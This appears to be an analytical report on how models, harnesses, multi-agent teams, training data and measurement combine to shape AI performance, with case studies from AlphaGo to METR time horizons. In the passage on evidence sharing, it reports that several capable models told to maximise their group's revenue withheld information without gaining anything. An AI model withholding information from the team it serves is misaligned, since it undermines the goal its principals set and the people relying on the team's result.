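Each of those scores comes from only 20 tasks, so noise alone can create the appearance of a ceiling. If a single agent and a team both have a true success rate of 45%, the single agent's score will still be at least 10 points too high or too low about half the time. When it is too low, the team will seem to help a weak agent, and when it is too high, the team will seem to hurt a strong one. Noise could easily account for many of the smaller differences, but it is unlikely to explain the largest ones, such as GPT-5 nano's rise on bug repair from 5% alone to between 25% and 35% in all four teams.

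The same regression shows no sign of a jump as models improve. Success rose roughly linearly with a general index of model capability, and a term that would have detected acceleration was almost exactly zero. The regression covered nine models, up to the level of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it is weak evidence about teams of much more capable models.

### When discussion spoils right answers

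Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a simple model in which discussion has a ceiling of this kind. Suppose that in each round of discussion, an agent with a wrong answer switches to the right one with probability a, and an agent with the right answer switches to a wrong one with probability b. If p is the share of agents that are right before the round, the change in that share is

(1 − p) × a − p × b.

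The gain is zero when p = a/(a + b). If discussion corrects 30% of wrong answers and makes 20% of right ones wrong, the break-even point is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. Agents that start at 40% accuracy improve to 50% after one round, then to 55% and 57.5%. Agents that start at 80% fall to 70%, then to 65% and 62.5%. Discussion moves both groups towards 60%, so it helps only agents that start below that level.

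As the model improves, the benefit of discussion falls at a steady rate to zero and then becomes a loss, with no jump at the break-even point. A better model might also be less likely to abandon a right answer during discussion, which would raise the break-even point. If discussion turned only 5% of right answers into wrong ones, that point would be 86%.

A checker can also raise the accuracy up to which discussion helps. If it accepts 90% of the changes that correct an answer and only 10% of those that spoil one, discussion corrects 27% of wrong answers and spoils 2% of right ones, so it helps up to an accuracy of 93%. Adding a checker can therefore make discussion help a team that it would otherwise hurt.

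This model would give a ceiling of 45% if discussion corrected wrong answers at 0.82 times the rate at which it changed right answers to wrong ones. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi chose that ratio to match Kim and colleagues' threshold rather than measuring it, so the agreement is not independent evidence for 45%. The model also assumes that the two rates don't depend on how many of the other agents are right.

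Discussion can make a team less accurate even when it leaves the average agent's accuracy unchanged. Suppose five agents each have a 70% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 84% of the time. If the agents instead copy each other at random until they all agree, the team is right only 70% of the time, because its final answer is one agent's original answer.

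### More answers instead of more agents

As with tools, a team's gain may come from extra attempts rather than from discussion. Five agents that debate for three rounds make 15 calls to the model, so a single agent's one answer is a weak comparison. A fairer comparison is to ask the model the same question several times independently and take the most common answer.

*PACE* (Parity-Aware Compute Evaluation) applies this distinction to nine published studies. Five of them compare teams with both a single answer and repeated sampling, giving 318 pairs of comparisons. Teams beat a single answer in 123 pairs, but 53 of those gains disappeared against repeated sampling. Only 15 of the 53 gains over a single answer had been larger than chance variation would explain, so many of the apparent gains were weak to begin with.

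One of the audited studies, by Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), separates the two effects especially clearly. Averaged over 14 combinations of model and benchmark, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time. A simple vote on the answers that five agents gave before debating was right 74.7% of the time, and their debate was right 71.5% of the time. Debate therefore scored 4.5 points above a single answer but 3.2 points below the vote.

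The 70 gains that survived do not prove that communication helped. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that showing a team is better requires comparing it with an alternative that used at least as much computation, while an alternative that used no more is enough to show that it isn't. Many of the sampled baselines used less computation than the teams, so some of the surviving gains might disappear with more samples.

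Across all the comparisons with repeated sampling or a matched budget, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average. We can't infer from this average how often teams help in general, because six of the nine studies were sceptical audits and one study supplied 180 of the 516 configurations.

*PACE* also reports a new experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 250 multiple-choice questions. Debate among five copies of the model used about as many tokens as repeated sampling with 22 separate answers. Debate was right 56.7% of the time, compared with 58.1% for repeated sampling. The difference is too small to show which is better, but debate is unlikely to be better by more than about 3.5 percentage points. The debating copies also ended up agreeing unanimously on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five separate answers.

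### Agents that talk to customers

In the benchmarks behind the 45% figure, an agent receives a task and works on it without further input from a user. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested the rule on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Another model played the customer and revealed information gradually, and the agent had to follow a written policy. The team consisted of an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that read and changed the database, and a policy adviser.

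Yang and Shi ran about 7,950 conversations with six models. The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and business that passed their checks for a working setup, and tied in the other. In the main analysis, the team scored an average of 28 percentage points lower. In two combinations, the single agent scored low enough for the 45% rule to predict a gain, but the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. When Yang and Shi removed the token limit for those two, the team at best tied, and it used 5.5 times as many tokens as the typical single agent.

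These results contradict the idea that a weak single agent is enough to make a team worthwhile. They leave open whether teams lose more as models improve. Yang and Shi measured each model's ability on businesses other than the one being tested, so that the same noisy scores would not appear on both sides of the comparison. Their estimate of the trend was negative, but its confidence interval included both a steep decline and a rise.

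The team also had a design flaw. Its orchestrator did not have the descriptions of the database agent's tools, and about three quarters of the orchestrator's orders to change the database were not carried out exactly as written. Yang and Shi had planned to fix any such fault and repeat the experiment, but they did not rerun the full set. A better-designed team might lose by less. The results also depended on which model simulated the customer. In the one tied case, using a different model for the customer gave the team a 10-point advantage.

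The adviser and the division of labour were supposed to prevent wrongful changes to customers' records, but Yang and Shi found no measurable reduction in them. In its other failures, the team more often ran out of tokens or did nothing.

### What copies of one model can reach together

Several copies of a model may still be able to do something that one call can't. In *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026) work out when this is possible in a simplified mathematical setting. They treat an output as a list of quantities, such as the number of references on each topic in a bibliography and the number that are invented. The designer can steer each copy only through broad instructions, and the model can produce only some mixtures of these quantities. Giving one copy a larger budget makes its output longer but doesn't change which mixtures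 are available.

They prove that combining outputs can reach something new only if it does at least one of three things:

- **It goes beyond what the model can produce.** If every list the model writes contains some invented references, keeping only those that appear in two lists may remove them.
- **It covers more kinds of content.** If each prompt yields references on only one topic, joining two lists covers both.
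- **It moves away from the model's limits.** If every available prompt pushes the model to an extreme mixture, combining two extremes can give a balanced one that the model could have written but no prompt would elicit.

These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan also derive stricter versions that determine exactly when combining helps. Voting can make a right answer more reliable, but it meets none of the three conditions because one of the copies has already produced the winning answer. With other ways of combining copies, adding a second one can make an unreachable output reachable, which is the closest this theory comes to a jump. The theory doesn't cover how valuable that output will be, and a designer with a model that follows detailed instructions might need only one call.

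Teams can also reach better answers if their members have different information. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that when every agent has the same evidence, discussion cannot add to it, although the extra computation may still help them use it. *PACE* tested agents with different information by dividing the evidence for a decision among five copies of Llama 3.1 8B. All five saw facts that pointed to a wrong candidate, and each also privately held some of the facts that pointed to the right one. A single call with all the evidence chose correctly 92.5% of the time. Agents that voted without discussion were right 7.7% of the time, and agents that debated were right 18.2%, still below the 25% expected from guessing. Every agent mentioned all of its private facts in only 6% of the problems.

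Llama 3.1 8B is a small model, but a more capable one would not necessarily share its evidence better. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models told to maximise their group's revenue, in a setting where helping had no downside for them. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together on code did worse than one alone.

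In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, the remedy depended on why a model failed. An explicit communication protocol roughly doubled the performance of models that lacked the skill to cooperate, while small rewards for sharing helped models that had the skill but withheld information. A builder who replaces the model in a team may therefore also have to change the team's rules, just as the new model in the earlier example needed a new harness.

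## What do data and measurement add to the other components?

Most of the experiments so far used existing models in different harnesses or teams. Data and measurement are harder to vary, because changing the training data means retraining the model, and some systems cannot run without a way to score their output. The best evidence comes from researchers who trained hundreds of models on different amounts of text, and from builders who removed parts of a finished system one at a time.

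### Model size and training text

In 2020, the leading advice for a developer with ten times more computation was to make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that size and text should grow in equal proportion. They summarised the results in a formula:

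loss = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token, so lower is better. E is the error a perfect predictor would still make, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra error from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra error from limited training data.

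The published constants were substantially wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding had made the fit worse. The published constants implied that a model should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the corrected ones imply about 20. The corrected formula is

loss = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

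The table shows what it predicts for a small model.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.53 |
| 10 billion | 20 billion | 2.33 |
| 100 billion | 20 billion | 2.24 |
| Unlimited | 20 billion | 2.17 |
| 1 billion | 200 billion | 2.33 |
| 1 billion | Unlimited | 2.17 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.13 |

Increasing both parameters and text tenfold lowers the loss more than an unlimited increase in either one. Adding parameters shrinks only the part of the loss that depends on their number, so the amount of text still sets a minimum loss.

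Yet the formula contains no interaction between parameters and text, unlike an earlier example that had a positive interaction but no bottleneck. Ten times more parameters reduce the loss by 0.197 however much text there is, ten times more text reduces it by 0.202, and both together reduce it by the sum, 0.399. Whether there is an interaction again depends on how the loss reduction is measured. Each tenfold increase removes about 28% of the avoidable loss (the part above E), and the two together remove 56%. Two successive cuts of 28% would remove only 48%, so parameters and text are complements when the reduction is measured proportionally.

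Hoffmann and colleagues chose a formula that adds the two terms, so the interaction would be zero with any constants and isn't an experimental finding, either.

They used their results to design a new model, Chinchilla. Its predecessor, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The corrected formula gives Gopher a size term of 0.050 and a data term of 0.132. Chinchilla used about the same computation, with a quarter of the parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. This raises the size term to 0.081 but lowers the data term to 0.075, so the predicted loss drops from 2.00 to 1.97. That small drop came with a gain of more than seven percentage points on the MMLU exam questions.

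Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, but later work has qualified it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio minimises the loss only for a fixed training budget. Developers now train some small models on far more text because small models are cheaper to run. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) recommends 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data for models that use diffusion, a different method of generating text. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work in which better data lowered the optimal number of tokens per parameter.

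The formula also extrapolates poorly. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) fitted it to Hoffmann and colleagues' lower-compute training runs and found that its predictions got worse for the higher-compute runs, which used up to 50 times as much computation. Their replacement includes the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update. In their formula, each added parameter also introduces some random error during training, and larger batches reduce that error, so model size and batch size are complements even when performance is measured by loss. They tested their formula on models of up to 2 billion parameters, far smaller than current commercial ones.

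### AlphaGo

Go-playing programs rely on measurement because they have to judge thousands of unfinished positions before each move. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo did this. A policy network proposed promising moves, and a search explored where they led. For each resulting position, a value network estimated the chance of winning directly, and rollouts played the game to the end with fast, crude moves to see who won. The program won 494 of 495 games against other programs and beat the European champion 5–0.

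Training the value network required new data, which the policy network supplied. When the researchers trained the value network on complete human games, it memorised them. Its error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. They then had the policy network play 30 million games against itself and trained the value network on one position from each, which reduced the error on new positions to 0.234.

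Silver and colleagues also rated versions of AlphaGo with parts missing. The ratings use the Elo scale, on which a lead of 230 points means winning about 79% of games.

| How the program judges positions | Without policy network | With policy network | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts only | 1,457 | 2,416 | 959 |
| Value network only | 1,655 | 2,177 | 522 |
| Both | 2,077 | 2,890 | 813 |

Adding rollouts to a system that has the value network increases the policy network's contribution from 522 to 813 points, an interaction of +291. Adding the value network to a system that has rollouts reduces that contribution from 959 to 813 points, an interaction of −146. So in this system the policy network complements rollouts and substitutes for some of the value network's benefit.

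The interaction between the value network and rollouts is harder to calculate because it requires a version that searches with neither, and none exists. A version with only the policy network scored 1,517, but it played the network's top-ranked move without searching. Using that score as the baseline gives an interaction of −186, which is misleading because the separate gains from rollouts and the value network would each include the benefit of search. Silver and colleagues call the two methods complementary because the combination beat either one alone, but that result shows only that each adds something when the other is present.

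These numbers are also less precise than they look. The version with the policy network and rollouts rates 239 points above the version with the policy network and value network, which implies it should win about 80% of the games between them. It won 61%, which corresponds to a lead of only 78 points. Errors this large could easily produce an apparent interaction of 146 points.

Even the signs of these two interactions depend on the opponent. The table below gives them in ratings and in win rates against Crazy Stone, a strong commercial program, with and without a four-stone head start for Crazy Stone.

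| Components | Elo points | Win rate, even game | Win rate, Crazy Stone ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy network and rollouts (value network present) | +291 | −18 points | +50 points |
| Policy network and value network (rollouts present) | −146 | −73 points | +9 points |

In even games, rollouts with either network already won at least 80% of the time, so adding the other network could improve the win rate only a little. When Crazy Stone started ahead, the program needed all its components. This resembles the earlier harness results, in which extra structure helped strong models mainly on harder tasks.

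Improving one component can weaken the whole system. One policy network, which averaged its predictions over eight rotated and reflected boards, won 69% of games against AlphaGo's standard policy network when both chose moves directly. Inside the full program, it won only 5%, because it took 55 milliseconds per position instead of 5 and the search could examine far fewer positions in the time allowed. Anyone who tested the policy networks only on their own would have chosen the one that made the full program weaker.

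AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned entirely from games against itself and combined the two networks into one. It also dropped rollouts, even though removing them from the 2016 program had lowered its rating by 713 points. Search remained useful. *ELF OpenGo* (2019), an open reimplementation of the later AlphaZero, reports that doubling the amount of search added about 200 points to its final model's rating.

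### AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind described in 2021, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that then held roughly 170,000 structures. The rules of Go determine who has won, but biologists had to work out these structures by experiment over several decades before a model could learn from them.

The measurement came from a separate institution, CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994. Entrants predict protein structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published. They can't tune their programs to answers they haven't seen, so a good result is hard to dismiss. In the 2020 contest, AlphaFold 2's median error in the position of a protein's backbone was about 1 ångström, against 2.8 for the next best group. The other groups could use the same archive and took the same test, so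 the gap came from what DeepMind added. The contest can't show how well the same design would have worked with a smaller archive.

DeepMind's ablations found that many parts of the design each contributed some accuracy. The most informative ablation removed both a module that handles positions in three-dimensional space and recycling, which feeds the network's prediction back in for refinement. Removing the spatial module alone lowered accuracy only slightly, but removing it when recycling was also absent lowered accuracy much more. The two parts therefore partly substituted for each other, which removing either one alone could not have shown.

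DeepMind also reported a data threshold for AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's structure by comparing its sequence with related sequences from other organisms. Accuracy fell substantially when there were fewer than about 30 related sequences, while having more than about 100 added little. The threshold applies to the data available for each prediction, and a builder can check it in advance by counting the sequences.

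### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) makes measurement part of its loop. The user supplies a starting program, which can be crude, and a scoring function that runs any candidate program and returns one or more numbers. AlphaEvolve selects earlier programs from a database and shows them, with their scores, to a language model, which proposes changes. It then scores the new program and stores it in the database for later rounds. On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20%.

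Google DeepMind tested the parts by removing them one at a time. Without the evolutionary search, the model kept starting from the original program. Other versions had less information in the prompt, could change only part of the program, or used only a small model. Each removal clearly reduced performance. DeepMind plotted the results against increasing computation, so there is no single figure for the drop in score from each removal. None of the tests removed the scoring function, because the system needs it to choose which programs to keep. The tests therefore can't show how much a better or worse scoring function would matter.

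Comparing AlphaEvolve with the earlier FunSearch system hints that the components complement each other. FunSearch could change only 10 to 20 lines of code and gave the model little context, and Novikov and colleagues report that it did not benefit from larger models. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines, gives the model much more context, and improves with better models. It also needs thousands of samples from the model instead of millions. But the two systems differ in so many ways that the comparison can't show which change made better models useful.

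Later work questions how much the evolutionary search contributes. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, an open system of the same kind, with two simple methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems. Each method had a $20 budget and used the same family of models. The first simple method asked the model for many independent programs and kept the best. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The second showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six.

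*ShinkaEvolve* (2025) had reported that choosing better programs to build on clearly outperformed random search. Its published ablation used one problem, packing circles into a square. ShinkaEvolve also beat both simple methods on this problem in Gideoni and colleagues' test, so the two results are compatible. An ablation on one problem may be weak evidence about the other eight.

On one problem from Fourier analysis, changing the formulation mattered more than the choice of search method. AlphaEvolve had improved the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521 (lower is better), and all three methods in the comparison found the same value. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem and its scoring program to allow a larger class of solutions. All three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large. This shows how much measurement can add, but because the change helped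 simple and complex searches equally, it does not show that measurement and search are complements.

Noisy measurement can also make a search choose badly. Gideoni and colleagues used search methods to design harnesses for competition mathematics, scoring each design on only three runs. The selected designs did worse on new questions than a simple majority vote. Suppose a search tries 20 designs that all have a true accuracy of 60% and scores each on 90 independent answers. By luck alone, the highest score will be about 70%, or about 74% with 200 designs. More searching raises the highest score without finding a better design. With a precise score, more searching would find designs that really are better, so search and measurement complement each other here.

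Google now offers AlphaEvolve to outside users through Google Cloud, and the API lets them choose the mix of models (*AlphaEvolve API reference*). Open alternatives have followed, and one of them, *CodeEvolve* (2025), reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

### A small case with batteries

Chen, Gui and colleagues (2026) varied both the model and the parts around it in *Battery-Sim-Agent*. Their agent estimates a battery's internal properties, such as electrode thickness, which engineers often can't measure without destroying the battery. It guesses the values, runs a simulator, compares the simulated voltage and current with the target curves, and tries again. A memory records each change and its result.

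| Model size (parameters) | Part removed | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | None | 30.08% |
| 14 billion | None | 4.02% |
| 32 billion | None | 3.33% |
| 32 billion | Expert knowledge | 5.44% |
| 32 billion | Detailed feedback, leaving a single error score | 6.64% |
| 32 billion | Memory | 32.94% |

The largest model without memory did about as badly as the smallest model with memory. The error also fell sharply between 7 and 14 billion parameters and hardly changed after that, which looked like a threshold. However, each average covers only eight cases, and a single failure could produce either effect. If seven cases had an error of 3.33% and the eighth had an error of about 240%, the average would be 32.94%. Errors that large are plausible, because in the study's larger benchmark, one version of the agent had an average error of 38% on the same type of battery, with a standard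 deviation of 100 percentage points.

Chen and colleagues did not test the smallest model without memory, so their table can't show whether memory and model size are complements. Memory reduced the largest model's error by 29.6 percentage points, or by a factor of 9.9. If the smallest model's error without memory were 100%, memory would have reduced it by 70 points but only by a factor of 3.3. Memory and model size would then be substitutes if the benefit is measured as the drop in points, but complements if it is measured as the ratio of the errors.

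The tests of detailed feedback come closer to a complete comparison. Giving the agent separate error values for capacity, voltage and current, with visual comparisons of the curves, cut its average error from 6.64% to 3.33%. When Chen and colleagues gave similar detail to a conventional optimiser, its error rose from 1.00% to 3.68%. This reversal would count as an interaction on any sensible scale, and a language model could plausibly make better use of a detailed description. But the optimiser's results come from a single case.

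### What removing one part cannot show

The missing battery result illustrates a general limit of ablations. Suppose a system solves 90% of its tasks, and removing either component A or component B alone reduces that to 50%. Both components clearly matter, but whether they are complements depends on a fourth number, the success rate with both removed.

| Success rate with neither component | Gain from adding A alone | Gain from adding A when B is present | Relationship in percentage points |
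|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 points | 40 points | Substitutes |
| 10% | 40 points | 40 points | No interaction |
| 40% | 10 points | 40 points | Complements |

The ablations would be identical in all three cases. When success is measured in percentage points, however, a large enough loss can show that two components are complements. If removing either one reduced success from 90% to 5%, they would have to be complements, because adding one alone could gain at most 5 points and adding it to the other gains 85. This follows only because success rates can't fall below zero. Log-odds and battery errors have no such limit, so a large loss on those scales doesn't show that the components are complements.

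Ablations can also understate a component's importance if another part can compensate for its loss, as recycling partly did for AlphaFold 2's spatial module. Their results apply only to the design tested. Rollouts were essential to AlphaGo in 2016, but the designers of its successor left them out and built the rest of the system to work without them.

Removing components in pairs would answer many of these questions with moderate effort. For a system with five components, ordinary ablation requires six versions, the full system and one with each component removed. Removing every pair as well adds ten more. Testing every combination takes 32 versions in total, and even that only compares each component's presence with its absence.

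### Fields without cheap, reliable measurement

These successes all come from problems whose answers people could check reliably, and builders often chose the problems for that reason. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve's dependence on automatic scoring rules out tasks that require manual experiments. We therefore can't tell from its results how much a similar system would achieve with worse measurement.

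Measurement can be too slow or too unreliable, and the two problems have different consequences. Suppose a chemist wants to test 2,000 candidate materials, ten at a time, and each test takes two weeks. The work would take almost eight years. If a better model meant that the chemist needed to test only 200 candidates, it would take 40 weeks. A better model can therefore be especially valuable when tests are slow but trustworthy, because it replaces some of the testing.

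When tests are unreliable, trying more candidates may only find ones that exploit the tests' errors. As in the earlier retry calculation, extra attempts help little if the checker can't tell right answers from wrong ones. A better model would still help by producing better candidates, but searching through them would help much less.

Even in mathematics, someone has to design the measurement. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve's users, found that experts worked for many months to discover which constraints and rewards would guide the system to valid solutions. The computer could then score candidates with little computation, but reported running times and computing budgets don't include the experts' work.

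A simulator can speed up slow measurements. Testing how a battery ages can take thousands of hours, whereas the simulator in Chen and colleagues' study needed about three seconds per run in one timing test. This works only where scientists understand the system well enough to simulate it. In one of the study's cases, nearly every setting the agent tried crashed the simulator. Only one of the first 20 runs finished, and only two more did in all the later rounds. A stronger model improved results only when the simulator produced usable output. OpenAI's o3 was considerably more accurate than the original model on most of the benchmark, but it also failed to make progress on this case.

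## Have deployed systems shown sudden gains?

Coding agents have an easy, reliable measure of performance that many other fields lack, because anyone can run a program and see whether its tests pass. Several well-known programmers say that these agents suddenly began to work in the last weeks of 2025. Several published series of measurements cover those weeks, so the claim can be checked.

### What programmers reported

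In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a former AI researcher at OpenAI and Tesla, said that AI agents "just don't work". According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, he still did about 80% of his coding by hand in November but left about 80% of it to agents in December. He concluded that models, particularly Claude and Codex, had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence". In a February post that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, Karpathy wrote that the change had not been gradual and that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

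Willison had described the change differently a month earlier, saying that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 were only incrementally better, but in a way that "tips across an invisible capability line". Fowler, who has written about software design for decades, quotes this passage in *November Inflection* (2026) and gives most of the credit to Opus 4.5 "coupled with the Claude Code harness". He adds that the Christmas break gave busy people two weeks to try the new models.

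Willison and Fowler both place the releases of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 in November. Epoch AI dates Opus 4.5 to 24 November and GPT-5.2 to 11 December, which fits Karpathy's account better. The error is minor in a recollection, but it matters for a comparison of activity before and after 1 November, because neither model was available for most of that month.

Karpathy meant something fairly modest by "work". He still advised watching agents "like a hawk", because they made wrong assumptions, built on them, and sometimes wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do. The main benefit for him was taking on more projects, rather than finishing the same ones faster.

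### Time horizons

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, a 50% time horizon of 214 minutes. Opus 4.5, released 109 days later, has a time horizon of 320 minutes, which amounts to a doubling every 188 days. METR puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and at that rate Opus 4.5 would have reached about 500 minutes. Opus 4.5, which programmers credit with the breakthrough, was therefore if anything a little below the trend.

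The larger increase came with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, which had a time horizon of just under 12 hours. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, which METR calculated before correcting its curve-fitting method in March 2026. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the old method made every curve slightly too shallow, which exaggerated the 50% horizons of strong models. The correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. Depending on how much of that reduction applies to Opus 4.5, the horizon grew by a factor of 2.2 to 2.8 in 73 days, compared with the 1.8 predicted by the trend since 2024.

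At the earlier rate, the gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would have taken 104 to 133 days, so Opus 4.6 arrived one to two months early. This estimate depends on which earlier rate is used. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original paper, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and at that slower rate Opus 4.6 was five to seven months early. Both figures are far below the ten-year minimum that AI Impacts uses for a discontinuity. Over the full six months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled every 88 to 104 days, which is close to the trend since 2024.

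These estimates are too imprecise to rule out a smaller jump. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, which includes the estimate for Opus 4.6. *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the series shows a trend over several years but not over a few months. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in METR's data that take between one and four hours, the range that mattered in 2025. The later task set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only five of them and estimated how long the rest would take.

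Opus 4.6's result depends heavily on a few tasks. Without the tasks whose details are public, its horizon drops from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference comes from four AI research tasks on which Opus 4.5 had succeeded between 0% and 50% of the time and Opus 4.6 succeeded at least 86% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate. The model's few surprising failures on easy tasks also lengthen its horizon, because they make the fitted curve shallower. If METR counted every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the horizon would fall from 12 hours to 9, even though the model's scores would be higher.

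A time horizon also leaves out some of what programmers value. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear success criteria that a computer can check. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the person in its time estimates to a new hire or freelance contractor who doesn't know the project, and notes that agents do worse on messier tasks. METR (2026) warns that the horizon isn't the length of time an AI can work independently. An agent could become much better at following a particular codebase's conventions without any change in its horizon.

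### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which links tests of different difficulty to put models on one scale even if they never took the same test. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The last column gives that trend line's value on each release date.

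| Model | Release date | Index score | Trend for the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.3 | 152.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 | 154.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 150.0 | 154.3 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 | 155.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 155.0 | 157.1 |

Opus 4.5 scored the same on the index as GPT-5 had in August, and three points less than Gemini 3 Pro, which came out six days earlier. If general ability had caused the change, it should have started with Gemini 3 Pro. But the index covers many subjects, and Opus 4.5 could have been unusually good at coding with tools but ordinary at other tasks.

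The best score rose 4.8 points between GPT-5 Pro in October and GPT-5.2 Pro in December, about twice the usual pace. But it had barely moved in the two months before that, and GPT-5.2 Pro only brought it back to the trend line.

Anthropic's models improved faster than the best available models, because Anthropic was catching up. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 144.4 in August, and Opus 4.6 scored 155.0 six months later. That is about 21 points a year, roughly 1.5 times the rate for the best models overall, though the exact ratio is unreliable because each score is uncertain by about two points. Claude Code users may therefore have been right that their own agent improved unusually fast, even though the best models did not.

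### Statistical tests for a break

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tests for a change in the index's trend up to December 2025. It compares a single straight line through the record scores with two lines that meet at a break. The two lines fit better, even after a penalty for their extra parameters. The best-fitting break is in April 2024, when progress sped up from about 8 points a year to 15, and the 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. This result isn't evidence against a break in late 2025, because Epoch AI excluded the first and last tenths of the dates from its search and so could not have placed a break in November 2025.

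Epoch AI's later report *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well eight kinds of curve predicted later results on four measures. On three of them, two straight lines worked best, one for reasoning models, which write out their thinking before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and progressed two to three times as fast. They arrived in 2024, so the acceleration again dates to more than a year before the programmers' accounts.

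The fourth measure, based on a coding test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. The test allows a model only five submissions and no external tools. Models may have learned to use tools better, which would not help them on this test, or developers may not have trained them for this kind of test. Epoch AI favors the second explanation and adds that it has only about a year of data on the older models.

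Even the acceleration of 2024 is open to dispute. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* dates the change in METR's series to February or March 2024, months before OpenAI's first reasoning model, and notes that several non-reasoning models already lie on the faster trend. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* suggests that the two series may share a measurement flaw, in which case their agreement is only weak evidence of an acceleration. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical re-analysis, found that four smooth trends fit METR's results up to GPT-5.2 about equally well.

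Later data allow a rough check of the claimed change. The record score on Epoch AI's index rose by 12.8 points a year from September 2024 to October 2025, before the claimed change, and by 15.0 points a year from December 2025 to June 2026. These rates are hard to tell apart given the uncertainty in each score, so any lasting break in general ability at the end of 2025 would have to be small.

Claims about 2026 are stronger. *Over eight months of progress in two* examines an apparent leap by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and gives two reasons for caution. Anthropic's own benchmarks may make its models look better than Epoch AI's independent tests do, and the model's lead may come from an unusually large training run that its successors won't match. METR's horizons can't settle the question, since METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. Globaia, an outside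 site, reports that METR has since estimated that progress at Anthropic roughly doubled, and that METR acknowledged the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

### Agents on GitHub

If agents suddenly became useful, their use should have jumped too. GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, has some evidence of agent use, because many agents sign their work or leave configuration files in a project.

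Coding agents were already in wide use before November 2025. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) looked for such traces in 129,134 projects and estimated that between 16% and 23% had adopted coding agents by the end of October 2025, with rapid growth since March. Adoption on that scale is hard to reconcile with the claim that agents didn't work before December. The count doesn't measure how much anyone used the agents, since one file is enough to mark a project as an adopter. It also misses people who switch the signatures off.

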